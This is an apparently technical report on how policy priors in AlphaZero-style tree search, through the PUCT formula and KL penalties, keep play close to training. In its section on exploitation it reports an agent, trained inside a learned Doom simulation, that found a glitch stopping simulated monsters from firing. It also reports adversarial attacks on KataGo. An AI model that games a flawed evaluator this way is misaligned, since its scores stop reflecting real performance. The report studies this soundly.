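# Policy priors in AlphaZero-style search: how far they keep play close to training

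## How AlphaZero-style search uses a policy network and a value network

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. It started from random play, knowing only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and played millions of games against itself. It then defeated a world-champion program in each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess engine. Although the method is general, a network trained on shogi plays Go badly, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

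AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, which the search uses to look ahead. Because the search mostly explores moves to which the network gives a high probability, the program's play tends to stay close to its play in training. Later Go programs such as KataGo and Leela Zero work the same way.

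### The game tree and the two networks

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which branches again for the opponent's replies, and so on until the game ends. A program that could hold the whole tree in memory would work backwards from the finished games and play perfectly, but the tree is too large for any computer. Go has 361 points and a game played to the end can last 300 moves, so a naive count gives about $361^{300}$ lines of play. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, gives that figure in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, and treats the tree's breadth and depth as separate problems with separate remedies.

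The policy network reduces the breadth of the search by giving each legal move a probability before the search begins. The search can then concentrate on a handful of moves out of hundreds. Within the search, this probability is called the move's prior. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) note in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the word has nothing to do with Bayesian statistics here.

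The value network reduces how deep the search has to go. It estimates the result of the game from a position, so the search can stop a few moves ahead and use the estimate instead of playing on to the end. In AlphaZero, a single network produces both the policy and the value, but people usually describe them as two networks for convenience.

### One pass of the search

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions over many passes. Each pass selects a path down the tree, adds one position, evaluates it and backs the evaluation up along the path. AlphaZero made 800 passes for each move of its training games.

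In an invented example, the search has made nine passes from a position with three legal moves. Evaluations run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Each pass through a move counts as a visit, and the move's Q-value is the average evaluation from those visits so far.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Q-value | Bonus | Q-value plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
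| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.825 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.550 |

A rule called PUCT makes the bonus proportional to the move's prior and shrinks it as the move's visits increase. The tenth pass goes to B, the move with the largest total. The search then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies to B, from the opponent's side, and continues down until it reaches a position not yet in the tree.

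The search adds that position to the tree and stores a prior for each legal move there. The value network then scores the position. In this example, the score is 0.40 for the player choosing between A, B and C. If the game had ended there, AlphaZero would have used the true result instead. Finally, the search carries the score back up the path and updates the average for every move along it. B had three evaluations averaging 0.60, and now has four averaging (3 × 0.60 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.55.

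On the next pass, B's total has fallen to about 0.74 and A's has risen to 0.82, so the search examines A. C's total is still only 0.56, even though the search has examined it just once, because its prior is low. If B and C swapped priors, C's total would be about 0.87 and the search would examine C next.

After the last pass, the program normally plays the most visited move. Visit counts are a safer guide than Q-values because a barely examined move can have a high average from one or two lucky evaluations, but it will get many visits only if that average stays high.

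AlphaZero's search averages position evaluations, whereas traditional chess engines use minimax, which values a position by the best line for each side and discards the rest. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network makes spurious errors, which tend to cancel when averaged over a large part of the tree, while minimax passes the biggest ones up to the root. They offer this as a likely explanation of AlphaZero's success but do not isolate the effect in an experiment. If they are right, averaging gives AlphaZero some protection from its own evaluation errors that does not come from the prior, and any estimate of the prior's contribution has to allow for that.

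### Training by self-play

Both networks learn from the search. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, searching at every move, and keeps two things for each position: the share of visits that each move received, and the eventual result. Suppose the 800 passes in the position above end with 280 visits for A, 500 for B and 20 for C. The visit shares are then 35%, 62.5% and 2.5%, and training pushes the policy network's output for that position away from 60/30/10 and towards those figures. It also pushes the value network's estimate towards the result. In symbols, training reduces

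$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here $z$ is the result, $v$ the value network's estimate, $\pi(a)$ the visit share of move $a$ and $p(a)$ the policy network's probability for it. The updated network plays the next games, and its new probabilities serve as the priors in them. In chess AlphaZero went through 44 million games in this way.

The policy network summarizes which moves earlier searches chose. Self-play training could settle too early on a few moves, so DeepMind's team mixed random noise into the priors at the root during training. Even so, only a tiny fraction of legal positions are common in the training games. "Trained play" here means the moves and positions that are common in those games, and the value network has had the most training on those positions.

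Search usually improves on the bare policy, but it is not guaranteed to. In an example from Jang, self-play games begin to end in early resignations, so late positions drop out of the training data and the value network gets worse at judging them. The search still reaches such positions, backs up the bad estimates, and may finish with visit shares that are worse than the policy it started from. Jang suggests forbidding resignation in about a tenth of the games to prevent this.

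### Exact rules and learned models

AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. Program code supplies the legal moves, the position after each move and the result of a finished game, so errors can come only from the network's outputs for positions that those moves would really produce.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, replaces the rules of the game with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The model works on hidden states, which are arrays of numbers that stand in for positions. One function turns the real position into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third returns a policy and a value for any hidden state. Training requires only that the predicted rewards, policies and values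 be accurate, so a hidden state need not encode the board faithfully.

MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, only training keeps the search away from illegal moves, and the search can continue past the end of the game. Errors can therefore enter at every simulated step and accumulate, as well as at the final evaluation. This report uses "evaluator" to mean whatever scores the ends of the searched lines, whether that is a value network alone or a learned model with its predicted rewards.

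Searching with a learned model does not necessarily weaken play. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs about a hundred times the search time used in training. Across 57 Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 passes, which the researchers suspect is because the model was less accurate than in Go.

### Measuring the distance from a policy

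To claim that a search stays "close" to its policy, one needs a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For distributions $x$ and $y$ over the same moves,

$$\mathrm{KL}(x, y) = \sum_a x(a) \log \frac{x(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(x, y)$ is zero when $x$ and $y$ are identical and positive otherwise. Let $x$ give two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let $y$ give them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(x, y) = 0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Swapping the order gives $\mathrm{KL}(y, x) \approx 0.51$, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

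The order of the arguments in a KL divergence can matter a lot. If the policy rates two moves equally and the search ends up putting all its weight on one of them, KL(search, policy) is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. KL(policy, search) is infinite, because the policy gives half its probability to a move to which the search gives none. The search can therefore drop a move completely under a penalty on KL(search, policy), because the penalty stays finite, but not under a penalty on KL(policy, search).

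AlphaZero's training loss implicitly includes a KL divergence. For fixed visit shares $\pi$, the loss term $-\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$ differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, p)$ only by an amount that does not depend on the policy network's output $p$, so reducing one reduces the other.

### Two senses of exploitation

When an evaluator is wrong somewhere, the harm can come from outside adversaries or from the optimiser itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) separates the two, and the distinction is worth keeping strictly.

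Self-exploitation happens when the program's own search chooses a move because the evaluator overrates it. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls much the same thing planner overfitting. A vivid example comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game *Doom* where the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In the least random version of the imitation, the agent averaged 2,086, but in the real game it averaged 193, slightly below the 210 that random play achieves. In early runs, an agent had found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, which doesn't work in the real game. When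 Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, the agent scored only 918 inside it but 1,092 in the real game.

That agent had no tree search and no prior. An evolutionary algorithm picked its parameters by their score in the imitation. The example shows what hard optimisation against a flawed evaluator can do when nothing keeps the optimiser close to familiar behaviour. It does not show how often a search with a prior does the same.

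An opponent can exploit the program by steering it into positions that it misjudges. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won every game against KataGo playing without search, 96% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 moves for each move it played, and 72% when KataGo simulated 10 million. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the strategy and used it unaided to beat superhuman Go programs.

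Self-exploitation and exploitation by an opponent may need different defences. Keeping play close to the policy could well limit self-exploitation, because it keeps the search away from strange moves whose only merit is an inflated score. But an opponent chooses half the moves and can bring about positions that rarely occur in trained play, where the policy may be as wrong as the evaluator. KataGo without search, which simply followed its policy, lost every game to such an opponent.

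Before the ring attack, Gleave and colleagues found an attack that tricked KataGo into passing too soon, and they blocked it with a hand-written rule. Such a rule stops one attack but does nothing about other moves that KataGo's own search might overrate. More search lowered the ring attack's success rate from 100% to 72%, but it could make KataGo more likely to exploit its own errors, because a wider search has more chances to come across an overrated line.

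There is also a theoretical reason to take self-exploitation seriously. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such reversals exist for practically any model that does not rank all policies correctly. The proof covers any set of policies that contains an open region, and a small neighbourhood of a trained policy normally contains one. Staying close to the trained policy therefore cannot eliminate the reversals, though it may keep them small. The theorem concerns learned models like MuZero's, and it shows only that the reversals exist, not that a search with a few hundred passes will find them.

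AlphaZero-style programs are extremely strong, even though they maximise an imperfect evaluator and so might be expected to find its errors and play into them. To what extent, if any, does the policy prior prevent this?

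## How the PUCT formula turns a prior into visits

At each position in the tree, the search sends its next pass through the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c \, P(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's Q-value, $P(a)$ is its prior and $n(a)$ is its visit count. $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The exploration constant $c$ scales the bonus. The worked example in the previous section used $c = 1$, so with $N = 9$ the bonus for move A was 1 × 0.60 × 3 / 6 = 0.300.

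A move's bonus shrinks with its own visits but grows with visits to the other moves, which increase $N$. This growth is slow, since $N$ has to quadruple to double the bonus of a move that gets no new visits. A long enough search will visit every move with a prior above zero, but an actual search can easily end before then.

### From slot machines to AlphaGo

The PUCT formula comes from work on the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces $K$ slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payoffs and wants to earn nearly as much as the best machine would have paid. A standard solution, UCB1, pulls the arm with the highest sum of observed average payoff and $\sqrt{2 \log t / s}$, where $t$ counts all pulls so far and $s$ counts the pulls of that arm. The second term is large for arms the gambler has rarely tried.

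UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, applies UCB1 at every position of a search tree, with the legal moves as the arms. It has no prior. In its basic form, it tries every legal move once before it returns to any of them. On an empty Go board, this takes 361 simulations for the first move alone.

Go programmers already had rough predictors of good moves, and Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, worked out how a bandit algorithm could use one. (A journal version followed in 2011.) The predictor gives each arm a weight $M$, and the weights sum to 1. Rosin's algorithm, PUCB, takes an upper confidence bound much like UCB1's and subtracts a penalty of

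$$\frac{2}{M} \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}.$$

An arm with a low weight starts with a heavy penalty, which fades as the pulls add up. Rosin proved that the expected loss relative to the best arm over $n$ pulls is at most $17\sqrt{n \log n}$ divided by that arm's weight. This bound does not depend on the number of arms, so a good predictor helps most when there are many. A bad predictor weakens the guarantee, by a factor of a hundred if it gives the best arm a weight of 1% instead of nearly all the weight. The formula's constants are better suited to proving the bound than to playing a game. If the favourite has an average reward of 0.5, an arm with a weight of 1% would not be tried until after about 2.3 million pulls.

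*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) says DeepMind's AlphaGo used "a variant of the PUCT algorithm", citing Rosin. The variant is quite different from Rosin's formula. It multiplies the bonus by the prior instead of subtracting a penalty. It also drops the logarithm and divides by $1 + n$ instead of by the square root of the visits, so a move's bonus shrinks faster as its visits accumulate.

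Under Rosin's rule, the predictor's influence on a poor arm eventually disappears. An arm whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best arm's ends up with about $1.5 \log t / \Delta^2$ of $t$ pulls, whatever its weight. Rosin's guarantee does not carry over to AlphaGo's rule, under which a poor move's visits stay proportional to its prior however long the search runs.

Sheppard (2018), in *PUCT formula*, noticed the mismatch and asked the computer-Go mailing list which rule DeepMind used. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, replied that he had tried both and found little meaningful difference in strength after tuning. The Go researcher Martin Müller recalled that his collaborator Chenjun Xiao had no success with an additive term like Rosin's, but did well with a third formula that multiplies by the prior and keeps UCT's logarithm and square root. Müller had never read a systematic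 comparison of the formulas or a principled argument for any one rate of decay.

PUCT with a uniform prior still differs from UCT. The exploration bonus keeps PUCT's form, and a move may still have to wait for its first visit. How long it waits depends on the value assigned to unvisited moves, which the formula does not specify.

### The value of an untried move

The rule needs a Q-value for every move, but an unvisited move has no evaluations to average, so the search uses a stand-in value called the first-play urgency. The AlphaGo paper sets the visit counts and evaluation totals of new moves to zero but does not specify their initial Q-value. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *mini-max with Policy and Value network* recalled asking Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, about this and getting no answer.

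Engines have settled on different answers:

- AlphaZero assumes a draw, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the guide to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero.
- MuZero starts untried moves at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, which in a board game means a loss.
- The chess engine CrazyAra also assumes a loss, as Czech, Korus and Kersting, in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, explain.
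- Leela Chess Zero takes the average value of the current position and subtracts an amount that depends on the combined prior of the moves already tried. The more of the prior the search has covered, the worse it assumes the remaining moves to be. The prior therefore acts twice in this engine, once through the bonus and once through the assumed value.

If the search assumes that untried moves lead to a draw, with a Q-value of 0.5, the prior restricts it much more for the player who is ahead. Suppose a player is losing and every move examined so far has a Q-value of about 0.3. An untried move looks better than all of them even with a prior of nearly zero, so the search tries every legal move once. For the winning side, with Q-values of about 0.7, untried moves look bad and the search stays narrow. The two players alternate down the tree, so the blog post *What the FPU?* (2024) estimates that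 at half the moves in the tree the search wastes more than 200 passes on bogus moves, out of a total budget of 400 to 800.

The value a program assumes for untried moves has a large effect on playing strength. In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave played 400-game matches in Go between programs that differed only in this value. With 32 passes per move, a program that assumed a constant won 13% of its games against one that assumed the average of the moves already explored. A program that assumed the best average found so far, as the Go program ELF does, won 38% with 32 passes and 27% with 512. An experiment that replaces the prior with a uniform one can therefore give different results in two engines because they treat untried moves differently.

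### Visits in proportion to priors

Because each visit lowers the visited move's bonus, the moves' totals level out at some common value $T$. Setting each move's total equal to $T$ and rearranging gives

$$1 + n(a) \approx \frac{c \, P(a) \sqrt{N}}{T - Q(a)}.$$

If all the Q-values are equal, everything on the right except $P(a)$ is the same for every move, so the visits end up proportional to the priors. After 800 passes, three equally good moves with priors of 60%, 30% and 10% will have about 480, 240 and 80 visits. The exploration constant doesn't change these numbers, because it scales every bonus equally.

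When the Q-values differ, a move with a higher Q-value has a smaller denominator and gets a larger share of visits than its prior, but the prior still multiplies the result. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* derives the same relation and interprets it as the solution to an optimization problem that penalizes moving away from the prior, which the next section covers.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero to balance a pole on a moving cart and compared the visits at the root with the policy network's probabilities. The visits stayed closer to those probabilities when the search used the learned prior than when it used a uniform one, which is consistent with the algebra.

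### How long an unlikely move waits

Suppose one move, the favourite, has almost all of the prior and all $N$ visits so far. A rival has a small prior $p$, and the search assumes that its value is $\Delta$ below the favourite's Q-value. The rival gets its first visit when its bonus covers both this shortfall and the favourite's own remaining bonus, which is close to $c/\sqrt{N}$:

$$c \, p \sqrt{N} > \Delta + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

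Solving for $N$ gives

$$\sqrt{N} = \frac{\Delta + \sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4c^2 p}}{2cp}.$$

The table shows about how many visits the position needs before the search first tries the rival. Evaluations run from 0 to 1, as before.

| Rival's prior | No shortfall | Shortfall of 0.1, c = 1.25 | Shortfall of 0.1, MuZero's growing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 220 | 220 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8,300 | 6,200 |
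| 0.01% | 10,000 | 660,000 | 117,000 |

Without a shortfall, the wait is about $1/p$ visits, and $c$ again cancels out. With a shortfall, the wait for a move with a very low prior approaches $(\Delta/cp)^2$ visits, so dividing the prior by ten makes the wait up to a hundred times as long. A shortfall of 0.1 roughly doubles the wait for a move with a 1% prior and multiplies it by 66 for a move with a 0.01% prior.

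The last column uses the formula that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, in which the exploration constant grows with the number of visits:

$$c = 1.25 + \log \frac{N + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}.$$

The logarithm adds only 0.04 after 800 visits, the length of a MuZero search in board games, and 1.94 after 117,000. It therefore has almost no effect on short searches, but it shortens the longest wait in the table by more than four fifths.

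A shortfall of 0.1 is also small compared with MuZero's. In an even position the favourite's Q-value is about 0.5, and MuZero assigns 0 to an untried move, so the shortfall is 0.5. With that shortfall, if the favourite has nearly all the remaining prior, a move needs a prior of about 1.5% to get even one visit in an 800-pass search. During training, random noise at the root gives some moves a better chance. A contributor to *mini-max with Policy and Value network* worried that AlphaGo would be "100% blind" to anything its policy network missed. This can be literally true of a search of fixed length, though it is too strong as a statement about the formula.

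The wait for a first visit also affects training, since the policy network learns from the visit shares. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* lists as one of AlphaZero's weaknesses that the search can improve the policy's estimate only for moves it has tried at least once.

A policy that spreads its probability more widely shortens these waits, but it may play worse on its own. AlphaGo's developers trained one policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved on it through self-play to produce a second. The second network beat the first in more than 80% of games when neither used search, but the first made the better prior. The developers presumed this was because humans pick a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

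### Several unlikely moves in a row

Each position in the tree has its own $N$, which counts only the passes that reach it. An unlikely move therefore leads to a position with few visits, and the search has to visit that position more times before it tries another unlikely move there.

In the simplest case, where all the Q-values are equal, a move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after about 100 visits to the position before it, and about 1% of the visits from then on. If the best continuation is another 1% move, the new position also needs about 100 visits before the search tries it, which takes about 10,000 visits at the root. A third 1% move takes about a million. The number of root visits needed to reach the end of a line is about 1 divided by the product of the priors along it. That product includes the opponent's replies, though a forced reply with a prior near 100% barely changes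 it.

Raising $c$ doesn't shorten these waits, because it has no effect when the values are equal. It does shorten the wait for a move that looks worse than the favourite, such as a sacrifice whose follow-up the search hasn't found yet. Suppose the sacrifice and the follow-up each have a prior of 1%, and each looks 0.1 worse than the favourite in its own position. With $c$ fixed at 1.25, the search first tries the follow-up after about 3 million visits at the root. With MuZero's growing constant, it takes about 320,000.

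The prior's effect compounds from move to move, which is the main reason it can keep the search away from whole regions of the game while hardly restricting the first move. An 800-pass search may well visit a move with a 1% prior, but it is unlikely to visit two such moves in a row.

### Delay and share

A low prior delays a move's first visit and then reduces its share of the visits. These two effects respond differently to what the search finds.

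Suppose a move with a 1% prior starts with an assumed Q-value 0.1 below the favourite's, and its evaluations match that assumption. With $c = 1.25$, it gets its first visit when the position has had about 220 visits, its second at about 590 and its third at about 1,100. An 800-pass search therefore visits it twice, which is rarely enough to show that a move is better than it first appears.

Now suppose that the first visit gives the rival a Q-value 0.1 *above* the favourite's, and that the advantage lasts. Most later visits go to the rival, and it becomes the most visited move at about 600 visits. A rival with a prior of 0.1% is not tried until about 8,300 visits, but then receives every visit until it overtakes the favourite at about 16,600. A low prior can delay a move's first visit almost indefinitely, but it does much less to limit further visits once the move has a clearly better Q-value.

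The formula treats a high Q-value the same way whether or not it is correct. If the evaluator overrates a 1% move enough to make it look 0.1 better than the favourite, that move becomes the most visited after the same number of visits as a move that really is 0.1 better. With an apparent advantage of only 0.02, the rival needs about 15,000 visits to become the most visited move. In an 800-pass search, a low prior can therefore stop the program from playing moves that the evaluator overrates slightly, but the program can still play a move that the evaluator overrates greatly if the search has tried it. These figures assume a steady Q-value. In a real search, the average changes as the tree below the move grows, and an inflated first evaluation may soon come down.

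### The effect of the exploration constant

A larger exploration constant $c$ brings forward the first visit to an unlikely move, but it also pulls the final visits towards the priors, because it gives the bonuses more weight against the Q-values. With a very large $c$, the search would distribute its visits in proportion to the priors, regardless of the Q-values.

The next table applies this to the rival with a 1% prior, whose value is initially assumed to be 0.1 below the favourite's but turns out to be 0.1 above it.

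| c | Visits before the first try | Visits before it becomes the most visited move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 430 | 860 |
| 1.25 | 220 | 600 |
| 2.5 | 150 | 2,400 |

An 800-pass search plays the rival only with the middle value of $c$. With the smallest value it tries the rival too late, and with the largest it finds the rival early but still gives most of its visits to the favourite. Changing $c$ can therefore make the program depart more or less from its policy, depending on the length of the search and on whether a move is being tried too late or getting too few visits once it is found.

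The constant also has to match the scale of the evaluations. Czech and colleagues start $c$ at 2.5 in CrazyAra, twice MuZero's 1.25, because CrazyAra's evaluations run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as MuZero's. The two settings have the same effect in a short search.

There is little direct evidence on $c$. In *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, Weiner, Montañez and colleagues treat search settings as a bias that helps only if it suits the game, but they varied the setting that shapes the random noise at the root, not $c$. In Connect 4, programs with a good noise setting won about 45% of their games, against 32% for programs whose noise was nearly uniform, though the researchers say they need more tests for statistical significance. They also point out that the noise setting was the only search parameter AlphaZero's developers changed between chess, shogi and Go. The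 developers therefore used the same $c$ for chess, with roughly 35 legal moves per position, and Go, with roughly 250, but this does not show that it was the best value for each game.

In *Generation and Evaluation of Exploration Terms for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave says that the constant must be tuned for each problem, and he also questions the rest of the formula. He generated every expression of up to eight symbols that could replace the bonus, about 4.5 million, and tested the 99,571 that met some basic conditions. On 1,700 Go positions, he measured how well a short search using each expression reproduced the choices of a much longer PUCT search. For each position he kept only the 32 moves with the highest priors, because at small budgets PUCT essentially never selects the others. In matches with 128 to 1,024 passes per move, the best new term for positions near the ends of the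 searched lines beat standard PUCT at every budget.

PUCT's bonus is therefore not the best way to use a prior, at least in Go with searches of this length. The experiment does not show whether a search would do better with no prior, because Cazenave required the bonus to rise with the prior and used long PUCT searches as the standard.

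## Search as value maximisation with a penalty for leaving the prior

DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT formula by hand rather than deriving it from an objective. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that the visit shares of an AlphaZero-style search approximately maximise the average Q-value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty is a KL divergence, so the search can be compared with other methods that keep a policy near a reference, such as training language models with a KL penalty.

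### The objective and its solution

Suppose a position has $|A|$ legal moves and $N$ visits so far, and let $y$ be any distribution over the moves. The objective is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}.$$

The first term is the average Q-value of moves drawn from $y$. Without the penalty, the best $y$ would put all its probability on the move with the highest Q-value. The best $y$ approaches the prior as $\lambda$ grows.

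Only one part of $\mathrm{KL}(P, y)$ depends on $y$, namely $-\sum_a P(a) \log y(a)$. The task is therefore to maximise

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) + \lambda \sum_a P(a) \log y(a)$$

with shares that add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one move to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $y(a)$ is the same for every move. Call it $\alpha$:

$$Q(a) + \lambda \frac{P(a)}{y(a)} = \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y(a) = \lambda \frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}.$$

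For the shares to be positive, $\alpha$ must lie above every Q-value. Raising $\alpha$ lowers every share, so exactly one value makes them add up to 1, and bisection can find it quickly.

Now put the move's actual share of the visits in place of $y(a)$. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the share $(1 + n(a))/(|A| + N)$. The factor $|A| + N$ cancels, and the left-hand side becomes

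$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)},$$

which is PUCT. A move's PUCT total therefore measures how fast the objective would rise if the move's share grew. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the solution as essentially the distribution that makes all the totals equal. Their common value, $\alpha$, is the level $T$ of the previous section.

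The three-move example at the start of the report has $c = 1$ and $N = 9$, so $\lambda$ is 3/12, or 0.25, and $\alpha$ is about 0.784. The solution $y$ is the "target" in this table.

| Move | Prior | Q-value | Visit share, with the extra visits | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| B | 30% | 0.60 | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| C | 10% | 0.40 | 16.7% | 6.5% |

A and B are both below their targets. PUCT sends the tenth pass to B, whose total is the higher of the two.

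### How closely the visits follow the target

Grill and colleagues prove two propositions about that choice. If visit counts are treated as continuous, PUCT gives each visit to the move whose count increases the objective fastest.

The other proposition is that the selected move's visit share is never above its target share. The visit shares and the target shares both add up to 1, so at least one move must be at or below its target. A move at or below its target has a PUCT total of at least $\alpha$, while a move above its target has a total below $\alpha$. PUCT selects the move with the highest total, so the selected move must be at or below its target.

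If the target stayed constant throughout the search, no move's visit share could differ from it by more than

$$\frac{|A| - 1}{|A| + N}.$$

With two moves and 50 visits, this is about 2 percentage points. With 800 visits, it is 4 points for a chess position with 35 legal moves and 24 points for a Go position with 250. Because visit counts are whole numbers, no selection rule could shrink the gap faster than in proportion to $1/N$.

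A constant target is a strong assumption, because in a real search every evaluation changes a Q-value and every visit changes $\lambda$, and both changes move the target. The bound describes how the visits settle once the Q-values have nearly stopped changing, and it can fail badly before then.

### How the penalty weakens

This table gives $\lambda$ for $c = 1.25$.

| Visits to the position | 2 legal moves | 35 legal moves | 250 legal moves |
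|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 3,200 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

Once the visits far outnumber the legal moves, $\lambda$ is close to $c/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the visits roughly halves it. MuZero's slowly growing $c$ makes the decline a little slower. The figures at the top of the last column are low because the formula adds one visit per move, and these added visits outnumber the real ones when a position has more moves than visits. The low figures do not mean that the search no longer depends on its prior, since 50 visits cannot cover 250 moves.

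Because the objective subtracts the penalty from a Q-value, $\lambda$ is on the same scale as the evaluations. A value of 0.044 corresponds to 4.4 percentage points of winning chances. Each position has its own $N$, so the penalty weakens unevenly across the tree. When the root of a chess search has 800 visits, a position further down with 20 visits and 35 legal moves still has a $\lambda$ of about 0.10. So the prior constrains the play that produces the root's Q-values more tightly than it constrains the choice at the root.

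### Which departures cost the most

PUCT's penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(P, y)$, with the prior as the first argument, while many other methods use $\mathrm{KL}(y, P)$. Writers disagree about which is "forward" and which is "reverse", so writing out the arguments is safer.

In this example, the favourite move has a prior of 99% and its rival has 1%. The table shows each divergence, before multiplying by $\lambda$, as the rival's share grows.

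| Rival's share | KL(prior, y) | KL(y, prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 100% | infinite | 4.61 |

PUCT's penalty is small when search adopts a move that the policy dislikes, but grows without limit as search abandons a move that the policy likes. The reversed penalty is larger for adopting the unlikely move, but if that move has a prior probability of 0.01, the penalty cannot exceed $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.61. A large enough advantage in Q-value will therefore justify dropping the favourite almost entirely.

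Maximising the Q-value under the reversed penalty gives a different solution:

$$y(a) \propto P(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose there are two legal moves, $c = 1.25$, and the Q-values are 0 for the favourite and 0.5 for the rival. The rival's target shares are then as follows.

| Visits | Rival's prior | PUCT's penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 66.5% | 16.1% |
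| 50 | 0.01% | 66.0% | 0.2% |
| 800 | 1% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 0.01% | 91.2% | 89.4% |

At 50 visits, PUCT's penalty restrains a move with a 1% prior much less than the reversed penalty would. At 800 visits, it restrains the move slightly more than the reversed penalty would, because it still requires some visits to the move with the highest prior.

Dividing the rival's prior by a hundred hardly changes the values in the column for PUCT's penalty. When that prior is tiny and the rival's Q-value exceeds the favourite's by $\Delta > \lambda$, the rival's share of the target is close to $1 - \lambda/\Delta$, which doesn't depend on the prior. The rival therefore gets more than half the target once $\Delta$ exceeds about $2\lambda$, which is 0.34 at 50 visits and 0.09 at 800. Under the reversed penalty at 800 visits, it needs a Q-value advantage of 0.20 to get more than half if its prior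 is 1%, and 0.41 if its prior is 0.01%.

This matters for self-exploitation because PUCT's penalty will not stop the search from choosing a move that the evaluator overrates by clearly more than $2\lambda$, however unlikely the move is under the policy. The reversed penalty would require a larger error for a less likely move.

With the reversed penalty, search would also never try some good moves. Grill and colleagues give the matching selection rule, whose bonus is $(c/\sqrt{N}) \log(P(a)/(1+n(a)))$. Suppose a move has a prior of 1% and an assumed value 0.1 below the favourite's, with $c$ at 1.25. PUCT first tries it after about 220 visits, as the previous section showed. The reversed penalty's rule never tries it, because the bonus can offset a value gap of at most about 0.09. Frankston and Howard call the reversed solution "an appealing formula" but suspect that it penalises the least-favoured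 moves too much.

The direction also makes a difference in training without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a strong Leela Chess Zero network that plays its policy's top move without looking ahead, and trained it further by self-play with a penalty on either KL(original, new) or KL(new, original). The best version of each gained about 16 Elo points, with margins of error of about 8, so neither direction produced a stronger player than the other.

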